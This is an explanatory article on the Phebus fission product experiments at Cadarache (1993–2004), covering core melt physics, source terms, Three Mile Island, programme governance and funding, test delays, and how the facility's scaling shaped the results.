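# The Phebus fission product experiments and the SARNET severe accident research network

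## Core melt accidents and the organizations that study them for regulators

The Phebus fission product programme, or Phebus FP, was a series of five experiments on nuclear reactor accidents that a French safety institute led at Cadarache, in southern France, between 1993 and 2004. The experimenters melted small quantities of reactor fuel. In four of the five tests, they followed the escaping radioactive material through a scale model of a reactor's cooling circuit and into a steel vessel representing the containment, the sealed building around a reactor. The institute, called IPSN until 2002 and IRSN afterwards, launched the programme in 1988 with the European Commission and the French power company EDF. Partners from North America, Asia and Switzerland joined them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, puts the effort at about 80 people a year. From 2004 to 2013,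 IRSN coordinated SARNET, the Severe Accident Research Network, through which about fifty organizations, nearly all from the European Union, pooled their work on the same kind of accident.

Clément and Zeyen (2005), in *The Phebus Fission Product and Source Term International Programme*, reported that several experimental results were unexpected and that some of them mattered for safety analysis. The institute's main duty was to give technical advice to the French nuclear regulator. Unusually, it also led this large international research programme, which was partly funded by EDF, whose reactors the institute assessed.

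### How a core melt accident unfolds

France's power reactors are pressurized water reactors. Their fuel consists of uranium dioxide pellets inside long zirconium alloy tubes, called the cladding. Water under high pressure flows past the tubes, picks up their heat and releases it in a steam generator before returning to the core. Radioactive material in the fuel must cross three barriers to reach the open air: the cladding, the wall of the cooling circuit and the containment.

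Most of that material consists of fission products, the lighter atoms left when uranium atoms split. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat, at first several per cent of full power and then less and less. Cooling must continue in order to remove this decay heat. A severe accident is one in which cooling fails for so long that the fuel overheats and the core melts or is heavily damaged.

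*Nuclear Power Reactor Core Melt Accidents* (Jacquemain, 2015), a state-of-knowledge book by French specialists, describes the sequence of events in a core melt accident. Many failures can start one, such as a broken pipe, a loss of river or sea water for cooling, or a loss of electrical power. For one series of French 900-megawatt reactors, IRSN estimated the frequency of core melt at about 7.5 in a million per reactor per year, with total loss of power accounting for 38% of that. Once fresh water stops reaching the core, the water level in the reactor vessel falls. With a 10-centimetre break in the circuit and no emergency injection, the fuel rods would be completely uncovered in 30 minutes. Other sequences take hours or days to reach that point.

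In normal operation the cladding stays at or below 350 °C. Between 700 and 900 °C it loses its strength, and if the gas pressure inside a rod exceeds the pressure in the vessel, the tube balloons and bursts. Gases and volatile elements that have collected inside the rod escape at this point. At around 1,200 °C the zirconium begins to react with steam:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂

The reaction releases 600 to 700 kilojoules per mole of zirconium, locally more heat than radioactive decay produces, and it speeds up sharply near 1,500 °C. If the steam cannot remove the extra heat, the metal gets hotter and reacts faster, which heats it further. The hydrogen produced can also burn or explode once it reaches the containment. Complete oxidation of the zirconium in a core would yield about 1 kilogram of hydrogen per megawatt of electrical output, or some 900 kilograms in a 900-megawatt reactor.

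The metal parts of the core melt or vaporize between about 900 and 1,800 °C. Uranium dioxide on its own melts at about 2,800 °C, but it liquefies at lower temperatures in contact with zirconium and steel. The rods collapse into a mixture of fuel and metal called corium, which decay heat keeps molten. Corium can break through the bottom of the vessel within tens of minutes or hours of the collapse.

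Fission products leave the fuel at very different rates. Nearly all the xenon, krypton, iodine and caesium has escaped by the time the fuel melts. The release of barium and molybdenum can be almost as high, but it depends heavily on whether steam or hydrogen dominates around the fuel. Usually, the fuel releases between a few per cent and 10% of its strontium and ruthenium. Experimenters have found no significant release of zirconium or neodymium.

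Steam and hydrogen carry the escaping material into the cooling circuit. As the gas cools, most of the vapours condense into aerosols, which are fine suspended particles. Some stick to the pipes, and the rest reach the containment. Because the aerosols include material from control rods and structural metals as well as fission products, their mass there can reach about 1,500 kilograms in a 900-megawatt reactor. The particles then clump together and settle. Jacquemain reports that the airborne mass has fallen by a factor of 300 about a day after the last releases, and by a factor of 2,500 after two days.

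The timing of any containment failure therefore matters a great deal. A hydrogen explosion, or the violent boiling that may follow when corium meets water, could break the building early, and a hatch or valve that never closed would let material out almost from the start. A slow build-up of gas pressure, or corium eroding through the concrete floor, would take longer to do damage, and by then most of the aerosol would be on the floors and walls.

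### Iodine, caesium and the source term

A 900-megawatt core contains about 2 tonnes of fission products. Iodine makes up less than 13 kilograms of this, yet a day after shutdown it accounts for about 6% of the core's radioactivity. It escapes easily from the fuel, and the human body concentrates it in the thyroid, where it can cause cancer. The French government therefore gives people who live near reactors tablets of stable iodine, which saturate the thyroid before radioactive iodine reaches it. Iodine-131, the isotope of most concern, has a half-life of eight days. Caesium escapes just as easily, but caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and contaminates soil and food for decades. The noble gases, xenon and krypton, escape more completely than either, but they do not deposit on the ground or build up in the body. Jacquemain writes that iodine determines how authorities manage the first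 phase of an accident, and caesium the medium and long term.

The source term is the amount, chemical form and timing of an accident's radioactive release. Regulators need it for almost any question about severe accidents because it links what happens inside a plant to the doses people outside receive. Planners use source terms to judge how close to a town a reactor may be built, and within what distance of the reactor people should shelter or evacuate. Engineers use them to design filters, and risk analysts combine them with the frequencies of different accidents.

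French analysts defined three reference source terms in 1979. S1 is the release from a containment that fails within a few hours, S2 is a direct release after the containment fails one or more days into the accident, and S3 is a delayed release along paths that retain much of the material. The table gives Jacquemain's orders of magnitude for a 900-megawatt reactor, as percentages of each group's radioactivity in the core.

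| Source term | Noble gases | Inorganic iodine | Organic iodine | Caesium | Strontium | Ruthenium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 80 | 60 | 0.7 | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| S2 | 75 | 2.7 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| S3 | 75 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

S3 supplied the technical basis for the emergency plans around French plants. In current studies it represents a release through a sand filter, which operators would open to relieve containment pressure 24 to 48 hours after the accident begins. The caesium release is more than 100 times smaller in S3 than in S1. The release of organic iodine, such as methyl iodide, is only slightly smaller, and in S3 it exceeds that of inorganic iodine, because organic iodine does not settle on surfaces and existing filters trap it poorly. An error in the chemical form of iodine can therefore distort a source term as much as an error in its quantity.

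### What Three Mile Island showed

The engineers who designed the first power reactors in the 1960s considered a core melt impossible. In 1975 Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that calculated the probability and consequences of such accidents. Many in the field, however, regarded such work as theoretical.

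On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators and shut down automatically. A relief valve on the cooling circuit then stuck open. The control room light showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it was closed while about 60 tonnes of water an hour escaped from a circuit that held 200 tonnes. The water-level reading they relied on was rising because a mixture of steam and water was flowing out past the gauge, so after five minutes they turned off the emergency water injection. After 112 minutes the water fell below the top of the core. The operators found the leak half an hour later, too late to save the fuel. At 174 minutes they restarted a pump, and the cold water shattered the hot, brittle rods in the upper part of the core. At 224 minutes about 20 tonnes of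 molten material ran to the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the vessel did not fail.

Nearly half the fuel melted, and nearly half of the gaseous and volatile fission products passed into the cooling water. Nine and a half hours into the accident, hydrogen burned in the containment and caused a pressure peak of 2 bar, well below the 5 bar the building could withstand. Only about 0.01% of the core's fission products reached the environment, and later studies found no effect on public health. But the authorities had no way to judge how severe the accident was. For days they feared that hydrogen in the reactor vessel would explode, which was impossible without oxygen, and some 200,000 people left the area.

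The accident showed that a core could melt in a commercial reactor, but it provided much less information about releases. The containment had held, and a great deal of the iodine and caesium had ended up in water, so the accident did not show how much would escape in a drier accident or from a leaking building, or in what chemical form. Even the state of the core remained unknown until engineers opened the vessel years later. Mailliat (2003), in *The PHEBUS fission products programme*, named containment integrity and the source term as the main safety issues in severe accidents. Phebus FP chiefly addressed the source term. According to the Joint Research Centre, its main objective was to reduce the uncertainty in estimates of the release.

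### Small tests and integral tests

No laboratory can melt a full-size reactor to measure what comes out, so researchers run smaller experiments and use computer codes to apply the results to real plants. Most of the experiments are separate-effect tests, each of which isolates one phenomenon. In the French HEVA/VERCORS series, for example, the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, heated samples of about 20 grams of used fuel in a furnace and measured which elements the fuel released. IPSN and EDF paid for the 25 tests, which took place between 1983 and 2002. Tests like these are comparatively cheap, and experimenters can vary temperature, atmosphere or fuel type one at a time, as modellers need.

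An integral test reproduces the whole chain of events in one experiment, from the melting fuel to the containment. In *The objectives of the Phebus FP experimental programme and main findings*, Clément (2013) argued for funding such tests because anyone who reconstructs an accident from small tests has to assume that the phenomena simply add up, and cannot be sure that the list of phenomena is complete. He added that integral experiments are the best way to determine the physical and chemical nature of some of the substances involved. Staff of IPSN and the Joint Research Centre had earlier written in the programme paper *The Phebus fission products* that the transport of fission products results from interactions between heat and flow, chemistry and radioactivity in the core, the circuit and the containment.

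Small furnace tests can miss interactions that affect releases, as barium shows. Large amounts of it escaped from the fuel in those tests, but far less came out in the Phebus tests that used a bundle of rods, probably because it reacted with the cladding and with iron from molten steel. A small fuel sample does not contain these materials in the same quantity or arrangement. Barium contributes substantially to decay heat, so the difference affects calculations of the accident itself as well as of the release. Jacquemain reports, however, that total releases of the other fission products agreed closely with the small tests. Integral tests like Phebus are expensive, few in number and hard to interpret because so much happens in them at once. They can also miss effects because they run at reduced scale and cover only some accident conditions. The two kinds of test work best in alternation, with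 separate-effect tests explaining the gaps that integral tests expose and modellers then correcting the codes.

### Technical support organizations and the French case

Regulators need people who can judge such evidence. In *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2018) uses the term technical support organization (TSO) for a body that a government or regulator designates or recognizes as its provider of expertise on nuclear and radiation safety. Some regulators, such as the NRC in the United States, keep this expertise in a department of their own. France, Germany, Belgium and others have used separate institutes.

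A TSO that is separate from the regulator analyses a safety case and gives its opinion, but the regulator makes the decision and is responsible for it. An operator such as EDF runs the plants and has its own engineers to argue that the plants are safe. The IAEA treats technical support to operators as a different subject, and its safety standards require arrangements against conflicts of interest in any organization that advises a regulator. Unlike a general research laboratory, a TSO must always maintain the knowledge that regulatory work requires, whether or not the topic is scientifically fashionable. Many TSOs do research for this reason. Research trains new experts and gives the organization enough staff to cope when demand for advice rises, although the IAEA concedes that it makes a TSO more expensive to maintain.

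In France these roles separated slowly. According to the history booklets of ASN, the later French regulator, the state set up an inspection service, the SCSIN, in the Ministry for Industry in 1973, and IPSN followed in 1976 to give it technical support. IPSN was part of the CEA, which developed nuclear technology and also built and operated the Phebus reactor. Energethique, an association with links to the CEA, says the reasoning at the time was that the assessors should stay at the CEA because the most capable experts worked there, whereas the Americans had split their atomic energy commission into one body for development and another for control. By the same account, IPSN's reports on EDF's plants were sometimes very critical, but the public could not see them. Mangeon and Pallez (2017), in *Réguler les risques nucléaires par la souplesse*, describe French nuclear safety between 1960 and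 1985 as a "small world" and attribute the flexibility of its early rules partly to how this network of institutions was built.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 strengthened the case for a system that was more open and more independent of the industry. According to a report of the Assemblée nationale, the parliamentarian Jean-Yves Le Déaut outlined such a system in 1998 at the prime minister's request. A decree of 22 February 2002 then took IPSN out of the CEA and merged it with OPRI, the radiation protection office attached to the health ministry, to form IRSN. The new institute had more than 1,500 experts and researchers, according to France Science's *IRSN*, and answered jointly to the ministers for defence, the environment, industry, research and health. The inspection service became the independent authority ASN in 2006, and IRSN remained separate from it until January 2025, when the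 present regulator, ASNR, absorbed both (ASNR, 2026).

IPSN launched the Phebus programme and carried out four of its five experiments while it was still part of the CEA, which owned the reactor. An institute with full legal independence from the CEA carried out the last one in November 2004.

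## How the partners agreed on, paid for and governed the programme

### From fuel damage tests to fission products

Before the fission product programme, the Phebus reactor was used for other safety research, most recently a series called CSD. Experimenters placed a bundle of shortened fuel rods in the centre of the reactor, raised the power while controlling the flow of steam, and recorded how the fuel broke down. A simple neutron imaging system showed them where the material moved. Jones, Zeyen and Sangiorgi (2015), in *Consolidated Interpretation Report*, a review for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), judge the series a success. It was ending in the late 1980s, leaving open what to do with the reactor and its team of engineers and analysts.

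They found a new task in a safety question about the French 900-megawatt reactors. If the core melted and the break in the cooling circuit lay downstream of the steam generator, the material escaping from the fuel would have to pass through the steam generator's narrow tubes before it reached the containment. The question was how much would stick in the tubes, and whether the operators could increase the trapping and keep the deposits in place. Whatever stayed in the tubes would not be in the containment if it failed later, and the water sprays there would have less to remove.

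The CSD tests could not answer this question because they studied damage to the fuel. The new plan therefore added irradiated fuel, a model circuit and a containment vessel. American researchers had already tested irradiated bundles in their SFD experiments, and Jones and colleagues regard the French concept as an advance on those. The programme began partly to keep a facility and a team at work, although the question it took up had been open since Three Mile Island.

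### Partners, money and data

Engineers had built Phebus for short tests, but the programme required it to run for more than a week before each experiment so that the fuel would contain short-lived fission products such as iodine-131. This required a new cooling plant and a larger reactor core. The building also needed stronger foundations and walls to meet newer earthquake rules, and the experimental circuits needed a separate building. Design and construction took five years and cost 80 million US dollars.

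The CEA, to which IPSN then belonged, signed the basic contract with the European Commission in July 1988. EDF's exact position is less clear. *The severe accident research programme PHEBUS F.P*, a paper by IPSN and JRC staff for a 1995 meeting, named EDF as a manager of the programme alongside IPSN and the Commission. EDF also provided the used fuel for one of the tests, FPT4.

Several organizations from outside the European Community joined after 1988: the NRC from the United States; the CANDU Owners Group, which represents users of Canadian-designed reactors; the Japanese bodies NUPEC and JAERI, later replaced by JNES and JAEA; and the Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute. The Swiss joined later. They are not on the 1995 list, but Bottomley, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *Annals of Nuclear Energy*, include the Swiss nuclear regulator and the Paul Scherrer Institute, a research centre,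 in their closing summary. The partners included regulators, public laboratories and industry representatives.

According to Jones and colleagues, the Canadian, American and Japanese organizations examined the French plans and helped to fund the experiments, and received access to the data in return. A laboratory in Idaho also helped to adapt an aerosol monitor to the conditions in Phebus, and one in Karlsruhe helped to adapt an iodine sampler. Other partners supplied results from their own small-scale tests.

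Because the European Commission was a sponsor, the nuclear safety organizations of all EU member states and many university laboratories could discuss the tests and their results without each paying to join. The group grew as the European Union expanded, and in 2005 Clément and Zeyen welcomed newcomers from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia, as well as from Bulgaria and Romania, which had not yet joined the Union. By then the Phebus network had more than 40 institutes.

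How the partners divided the cost is much harder to establish. Jones and colleagues name finance as a notable difficulty in starting the programme but give no amounts, and Bottomley and colleagues give neither a total cost nor a breakdown. The 80 million dollars covered only construction before the first test, and left out more than a decade of operation, cleaning and analysis. *Reactor safety programme activities in the area of source term analysis*, a notice on the Commission's research information service, CORDIS, records that the Commission set aside 500,000 ecu, the unit that preceded the euro, for research by national organizations from 1988 to 1991. It offered to pay half the cost of each project. Chemistry work in support of Phebus FP was only one of several subjects, so the sum does not show what the Commission paid for the experiments.

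Participants published some of their analyses of the results, but others stayed in meeting minutes and internal reports. The JRC became concerned that governments and industry in the European Union were not receiving this information and that it might eventually be lost, so it began to issue consolidation reports. The report by Jones and colleagues appeared about two decades after the two tests it covers.

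### What the Joint Research Centre contributed

The contract came at a convenient time for the JRC, because a large experiment with a French institute suited the centre's new brief. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Annual Report* (1989), the Commission was reforming the centre in 1988 by reorganizing it into nine institutes and asking it to work more closely with member states' national laboratories. Its main research topics included preventing accidents and limiting their effects. The Council of Ministers formally approved the centre's new research programmes on 14 October 1988, about three months after the Phebus contract was signed.

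Jones and colleagues, writing for the JRC, state that the JRC took a leading role among the international partners. It helped choose the tests, and its institute in Karlsruhe examined the used fuel rods for cracks and deformation before they went to Cadarache. It also set up the Interpretation Circles, voluntary groups in which analysts from many organizations worked on the results.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) assigned some of its staff to the French technical and analytical teams, and they worked closely together. In 2005, for example, Roland Zeyen of the JRC gave a Cadarache address and an IRSN email address on the paper he wrote with Bernard Clément of IRSN. If the JRC's estimate of about 80 people a year applies to the whole period from 1993 to 2004, the work took nearly a thousand person-years. The estimate does not separate French staff from those of the partners.

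### Committees and the choice of tests

A Steering Committee met twice a year and took the main decisions. Two bodies created under the Commission's contract advised it. The Technical Group assessed equipment, instruments and operating procedures. The Scientific Analysis Working Group helped define the tests, calculated in advance how each was likely to run, and analysed the results. A small financial group checked the two main partners' spending against the contract. Between committee meetings, a programme group scheduled the work, distributed information and referred anything beyond daily management to the committee.

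Organizations from the member states had no seats of their own on the Steering Committee, where the JRC represented them, but their specialists worked directly in the technical and analytical groups. The overseas partners could propose changes to the tests, which the working groups and then the committee discussed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, explained in *Phebus-FP Program* (2002) that the Interpretation Circles reported to the Scientific Analysis Working Group, which then recommended further work and test plans to the Steering Committee. A partner that wanted to influence the next experiment therefore had good reason to contribute competent analysts as well as money. The advisory committee called the programme an outstanding example of international cooperation.

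The planners chose to study phenomena that mattered in several kinds of accident, such as large and small breaks in the cooling circuit, rather than reproduce one particular accident. They selected phenomena that researchers could study properly only with real fission products. Some early ideas went further, such as passing the stream from the melting bundle through a pool of water to measure how much the pool retained, injecting water into the circuit, and even studying biological effects.

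The partners discarded all of these ideas, for reasons that Jones and colleagues do not give. They settled on aims that they could pursue with a single basic circuit: to study how the fuel broke down and what it released, how much of this stayed in the circuit, and how the rest behaved in the containment vessel. They planned six tests, numbered FPT0 to FPT5. They knew that six could not cover every condition in a core melt accident, but thought that six would provide a good basis for checking computer codes and would fit both the budget and the remaining life of the reactor.

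When the first test took place, the partners had fully defined only FPT0, FPT1 and FPT2. Proposals for the other three tests included a much higher pressure, conditions typical of boiling water reactors, a bed of fuel debris, and air instead of steam. Another was to use fuel with a very high burnup, meaning that it had already produced a great deal of energy in a reactor, or mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium. Leaving these three tests open allowed the partners to adjust the programme as they learned more. FPT4 used the debris bed. FPT3 instead studied the effect of a boron carbide control rod, which newer pressurized water reactors and boiling water reactors use.

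### Licensing, delays and rising costs

The French government authorized the modified facility by a decree of 7 November 1991. Commissioning ran from September 1992 to October 1993, and on 18 November the nuclear safety directorate, then the regulator, approved FPT0. IPSN advised the directorate, so the directorate was licensing its own adviser's experiment. The test took place on 2 December.

The experiment caused some public alarm. Later that month the parliamentarian Didier Mathus, in *Centre d'etudes nucleaires de Cadarache*, a written question to the environment minister, mentioned fear in France and alarmist predictions in Germany. He asked whether France could host fewer of the tests, since the programme was international. The minister replied in March 1994 that no other reactor in Europe was suitable. He added that four sealed barriers had contained the radioactive material throughout,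 and that journalists and representatives of environmental groups had been able to follow the experiment by video with live commentary.

The minister named IPSN as the operator of the reactor, but *The PHEBUS Facility and Related Studies* (Belpomo, Cabrillat and Dousson, 2005) lists the CEA as the operator and IRSN as the manager of the programme. IRSN's separation from the CEA in 2002 largely explains the difference, and it left IRSN dependent on a reactor operated by the CEA for FPT3.

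According to Mathus, the press expected five more experiments by 1998, about one a year. The dates in Clément and Zeyen show that the actual pace was much slower.

| Test | Date | Approximate time since the previous test |
|---|---|---|
| FPT0 | 2 December 1993 | – |
| FPT1 | 26 July 1996 | 2 years 8 months |
| FPT4 | 22 July 1999 | 3 years |
| FPT2 | 12 October 2000 | 1 year 3 months |
| FPT3 | 18 November 2004 | 4 years 1 month |

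More than two years of work separated one test from the next, and cleaning accounted for much of that time, according to *PHEBUS Facility*, an IPSN paper by Fabre, Gouhier and colleagues. The test fuel contained about 200,000 curies (an older unit of radioactivity), of which some 60,000 passed into the circuits. After four weeks, decay had reduced this to about 500 curies, but people still had to enter the sealed vessel that housed the circuits, remove the old equipment and install the new.

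Staff first spent about three months removing the most radioactive spots by remote control. Workers in ventilated suits then dismantled the circuit by hand in a cramped space, each working at most two hours a day. Cleaning the vessel after FPT1 took another three months. The team then rebuilt the circuits and tested them together with the reactor. FPT4 had filters inside the test device instead of the full circuit and containment, which probably explains why FPT2 could follow it so quickly. The long gap before FPT3 overlapped with heavy maintenance of the facility.

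Belpomo and colleagues say the programme's cost rose especially because the vessel was repeatedly contaminated during dismantling, which made access more and more difficult. They do not mention any dispute between the partners over who should pay for the increase.

### The sixth test

The partners never carried out FPT5. After FPT1, Fabre and colleagues still expected four more tests, which would have made six. In May 2002 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards already wrote of five. Clément, Hanniet-Girault and colleagues (2003), in *LWR severe accident simulation*, wrote that six tests were originally planned and that four were complete. In September 2005 Belpomo and Dousson of the CEA, in their conference slides *The PHEBUS Facility and Related Studies*, listed FPT5 as the first test of a successor programme, ST-LOC, with a new date of 2012. None of these authors reports a formal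 decision to cancel it.

The planned subject of FPT5 changed along with the programme. Jones and colleagues list air among the conditions that the original series was meant to explore, but none of the five completed tests included it. By 2002 the planners had moved air, high-burnup fuel and MOX fuel to a proposed follow-on called Phebus-2K. ST-LOC, in turn, was to include two tests on loss-of-coolant accidents and three fission product tests, one with high-burnup fuel, one with MOX fuel and one in which water would flood the overheated rods. FPT5 would therefore most likely have studied either air or a more demanding type of fuel.

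Omitting air left a significant gap. Air can reach the fuel, for example after the reactor vessel fails, and it turns ruthenium into a volatile oxide. Clément and Zeyen report that air may increase the release of ruthenium from the core by a factor of 10 to 50 compared with steam alone, and that in the short term ruthenium is as radiotoxic as iodine. IRSN, the CEA and EDF studied the problem in the International Source Term Programme, but only with separate-effect tests.

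Lack of money was the clearest obstacle to further tests in the reactor. IRSN had planned to run ST-LOC from 2007 to 2012, and experts met in Madrid in November 2003 to consider it as a joint project with the OECD. To avoid earlier difficulties, the plan limited the experimental aims and simplified the manual work in the vessel. Belpomo and colleagues report that ST-LOC was still postponed for lack of international funding. There was also a technical reason to postpone the loss-of-coolant tests, since potential participants first wanted to see the results of cheaper tests on single rods.

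Scientists were divided on whether more large tests were needed. In 2002 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expected the follow-on programmes to produce important data "not otherwise obtainable", but warned that they would require a long commitment. In 2005 Belpomo and colleagues saw no clear immediate need for more integral tests on severe accidents, a question an international group of experts was still studying, and suggested other uses for the reactor, from fuel research to training. The original partners had paid for the facility before it existed, but their successors were unwilling to pay for more tests there even though it had proved itself. By then its running costs were rising and much of the most urgent information had been obtained.

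The CEA planned to continue dismantling the FPT3 circuits until 2008. The final test report appeared in December 2010, six years after the experiment and 22 years after the contract. In June 2012, about 200 experts from 23 countries attended the closing seminar in Aix-en-Provence. The facility has since been dismantled.

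## The test facility and the five experiments

In a Phebus experiment the fuel took about five hours to degrade and melt. Measurements continued for about four days, and laboratory work on the samples lasted for years.

Belpomo and colleagues describe a pool-type reactor whose 1,816 fuel rods could reach 38 megawatts, or run at 20 megawatts for several days. Engineers called these rods the driver core because their neutrons heated the test fuel from within by splitting its uranium atoms. In a real accident, decay heat melts the core. The test bundle needed the reactor's heat because its 20 short rods produced little decay heat and lost much of it through the sides of the bundle.

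The test fuel sat in a sealed cell, 124 millimetres across, in the middle of the driver core. The cell had its own cooling loop and would protect the driver core if the test device failed. The safety design allowed for up to 6 kilograms of molten irradiated fuel. A pipe led from the cell to the building next door, where the model cooling circuit and containment vessel stood inside a 350-cubic-metre leaktight housing.

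### One test from start to finish

FPT1, run in July 1996, tested a bundle of 18 used fuel rods, two fresh ones and a control rod of silver, indium and cadmium (Mascari, Massone and colleagues, 2022, *PHEBUS FPT1 Uncertainty Application with the MELCOR 2.2 Code*). A sleeve of zirconia, a heat-resistant ceramic, insulated the bundle. The used rods came from BR3, a small reactor at Mol in Belgium, and were only 1 metre long.

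To restore the fuel's iodine-131, the operators first ran the driver core for about a week while water cooled the bundle. At constant power, the iodine-131 present after *t* days, as a fraction of the maximum it can reach, is

1 − 2^(−t/8)

Iodine-131 reaches half of its equilibrium level after eight days of irradiation and three quarters after sixteen, so each extra day adds less than the one before. The operators then shut the reactor down and waited 36 hours for conditions in the circuit to settle, during which about 12% of the iodine-131 decayed. Meanwhile, they drained the bundle, closed a valve beneath it and opened the line to the model circuit.

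The experiment proper began when the operators injected steam at the bottom of the bundle at 2.2 grams per second. For a little over two hours they held the power at three successive levels to calibrate the bundle's thermal behaviour. They then raised it on a schedule that analysts had calculated in advance. Jones and colleagues date the runaway reaction of steam with the cladding to between 2.5 and 3.2 hours after the start. Over the next hour and a quarter a molten pool formed and spread, and the power rose a second time at about 4 hours. The remaining metal in the lower part of the bundle oxidized last. The operators shut down the driver core at 4.9 hours and kept the steam flowing until 5.2 hours, when they isolated the containment vessel from the circuit.

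The steam, partly converted to hydrogen, left the bundle at temperatures of up to about 1,600 °C. It rose through a cone into a pipe with a 30-millimetre bore, turned a right angle and flowed about 10 metres horizontally into the next building. Heaters kept the pipe wall at 700 °C to minimise the material sticking to it. At 2 bar, steam flowing at 2.2 grams per second would cross the horizontal line in about a second and a half, leaving little time for slow chemical reactions.

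The line then narrowed to 20 millimetres and became a single inverted U-tube, which represented the steam generator. External coolant held the tube wall at 150 °C, so the gas cooled by more than 500 degrees within a few metres. A final pipe, also at 150 °C, led to the containment vessel.

The vessel was an upright cylinder of polished stainless steel with a volume of 10 cubic metres and a 100-litre sump in its floor. Gas and particles entered through a nozzle that pointed upwards. Three cylindrical condensers hung above the nozzle. Their painted surfaces represented the painted walls and equipment of a real containment, where paint can absorb iodine and later release it. The designers kept the vessel's walls warm so that steam would condense on the cooled parts of the condensers. The team could collect and measure the water there before draining it into the sump.

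In FPT1, condensation stopped after 6.4 hours, and nearly all the particles had left the air by 8.3 hours. The team waited until about 64 hours had passed because the iodine measurements required steady conditions. They then washed the deposits from the floor into the sump, raised the gas temperature and followed the iodine for another 18 hours.

Some samples had to be removed soon after the test because their iodine-131 was decaying. Fabre and colleagues describe remote handling devices that detached a sampler, resealed the circuit and moved the sampler to a shielded cell, disturbing its contents as little as possible. During cleaning, staff rinsed different parts of the circuit separately, with water and additives or with nitric acid, and measured what came off. This helped them complete a mass balance, in which the amount of an element in the original fuel should equal the sum of what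 stayed in the bundle, stuck in the circuit and reached the vessel.

After FPT3, the team took X-ray-like images of the wrecked bundle inside its test device. They planned to fill the device with a solidifying material before sending it away for cutting, so that loose debris would stay in place and specialists could examine slices at known heights. In *Fuel and fission product behaviour in early phases of a severe accident*, Barrachin, Gavillet and colleagues studied sections of the FPT2 bundle at 823 and 900 millimetres, near the top, and identified places where fuel and cladding had reacted and melted together.

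### What a scale of 1 to 5,000 means

Clément and Zeyen give the scale of the bundle, the circuit and the vessel as roughly 1 to 5,000 relative to a French 900-megawatt plant. The ratio applies to volumes and quantities of material, so the 10-cubic-metre vessel corresponds to a containment of 50,000 cubic metres, and 2.2 grams of steam per second corresponds to 11 kilograms per second. Reducing the released material and the gas around it by the same factor keeps concentrations the same. This matters because concentration strongly affects how vapours condense into particles, how often the particles collide and how fast substances react.

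Reducing a volume by a factor of 5,000 while keeping its proportions makes each side about 17 times shorter, because 17 × 17 × 17 is about 4,900. A rod in a 900-megawatt reactor contains about 3.66 metres of fuel. At one seventeenth of that length, it would measure 21 centimetres and would show little of how molten material runs down a rod and freezes lower down. The designers instead used rods similar to those in a power reactor but 1 metre long, a reduction by a factor of 3.7, and achieved the rest of the reduction by using very few of them.

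The facility's scale was only approximately 1 to 5,000. A 900-megawatt core has 157 assemblies of 264 rods, or 41,448 rods with about 152 kilometres of fuel in total. The Phebus bundle had 20 metres, which gives a fuel scale of about 1 to 7,600, so the bundle was rather small for its vessel. With the same burnup and the same fraction released, concentrations in the vessel would be about a third lower than in the plant.

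Surfaces caused a larger distortion. If a vessel keeps its shape but becomes 17 times smaller in every direction, its surface area falls by a factor of about 290 and its volume by about 5,000. Each cubic metre of gas then has 17 times as much wall and floor around it. The reduced height also changes how quickly particles settle. If the gas is well mixed, and particles fall at speed *v* through a space of height *H*, the airborne mass *m* declines as

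dm/dt = −(v/H) m

In a vessel one-seventeenth as high, particles of a given size therefore settle out 17 times faster. They also have less time to collide and clump, so Jones and colleagues report that clumping played a smaller part in Phebus than it would in a reactor containment. The tests could show whether a computer code calculated settling correctly for this vessel, but the measurements did not directly show how long a real containment would take to clear.

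Iodine chemistry also depends on surfaces. According to the NRC's *Findings and Use of Results from Phébus-FP Tests*, the programme did not scale the experiments for containment chemistry. The vessel's surface-to-volume ratio and type of paint differed from those of a plant. The vessel also lacked electric cables, whose insulation can break down in a real containment and release compounds that compete in the reactions with iodine. Applying the iodine results to a plant therefore requires a model tested against other experiments.

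The U-tube was much shorter than the tubes of a real steam generator, but this mattered less because most of the deposits formed within its length. The designers chose its diameter to reproduce the gas speeds and concentrations expected after a break in the cold part of the cooling circuit.

The accident also took less time in the small bundle than it would in a full core. In a full core, the centre can melt while the edge remains intact, so different stages of damage overlap. Conditions across the 20 rods were much more uniform, so each stage released its own mixture of elements, whereas a reactor would probably release a more blended one. This difference affects the chemistry because two elements can react in the circuit only if they are there at the same time.

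### What each test changed

The table combines test conditions from Clément and Zeyen and from Jones and colleagues. Burnup is in gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium. A pH of 5 is mildly acidic and a pH of 9 is alkaline. The pH matters because dissolved iodine escapes into the air more easily from acidic water.

| Test | Date | Fuel | Burnup | Control rod | Steam supply | Sump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
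| FPT0 | December 1993 | Fresh rods, irradiated for 9 days in Phebus | Trace | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plentiful | pH 5 |
| FPT1 | July 1996 | Used BR3 rods | 23 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plentiful | pH 5 |
| FPT4 | July 1999 | Debris bed of used EDF fuel | 38 (the NRC gives 32) | None | Steam, part of which by-passed the bed | None |
| FPT2 | October 2000 | Used BR3 rods | 32 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Scarce | pH 9, evaporating |
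| FPT3 | November 2004 | Used BR3 rods | 24 | Boron carbide | Scarce | pH 5, evaporating |

The burnup of the FPT4 fuel is uncertain. Clément and Zeyen give 38, as do Jones and colleagues, but the two works print essentially the same table, so they count as one source. The NRC gives 32, which is the figure the other two works give for FPT2. It gives no burnup for FPT2, so it may have confused the two tests. The figure of 38 is more credible because Clément and Zeyen worked for the two organizations that led the programme.

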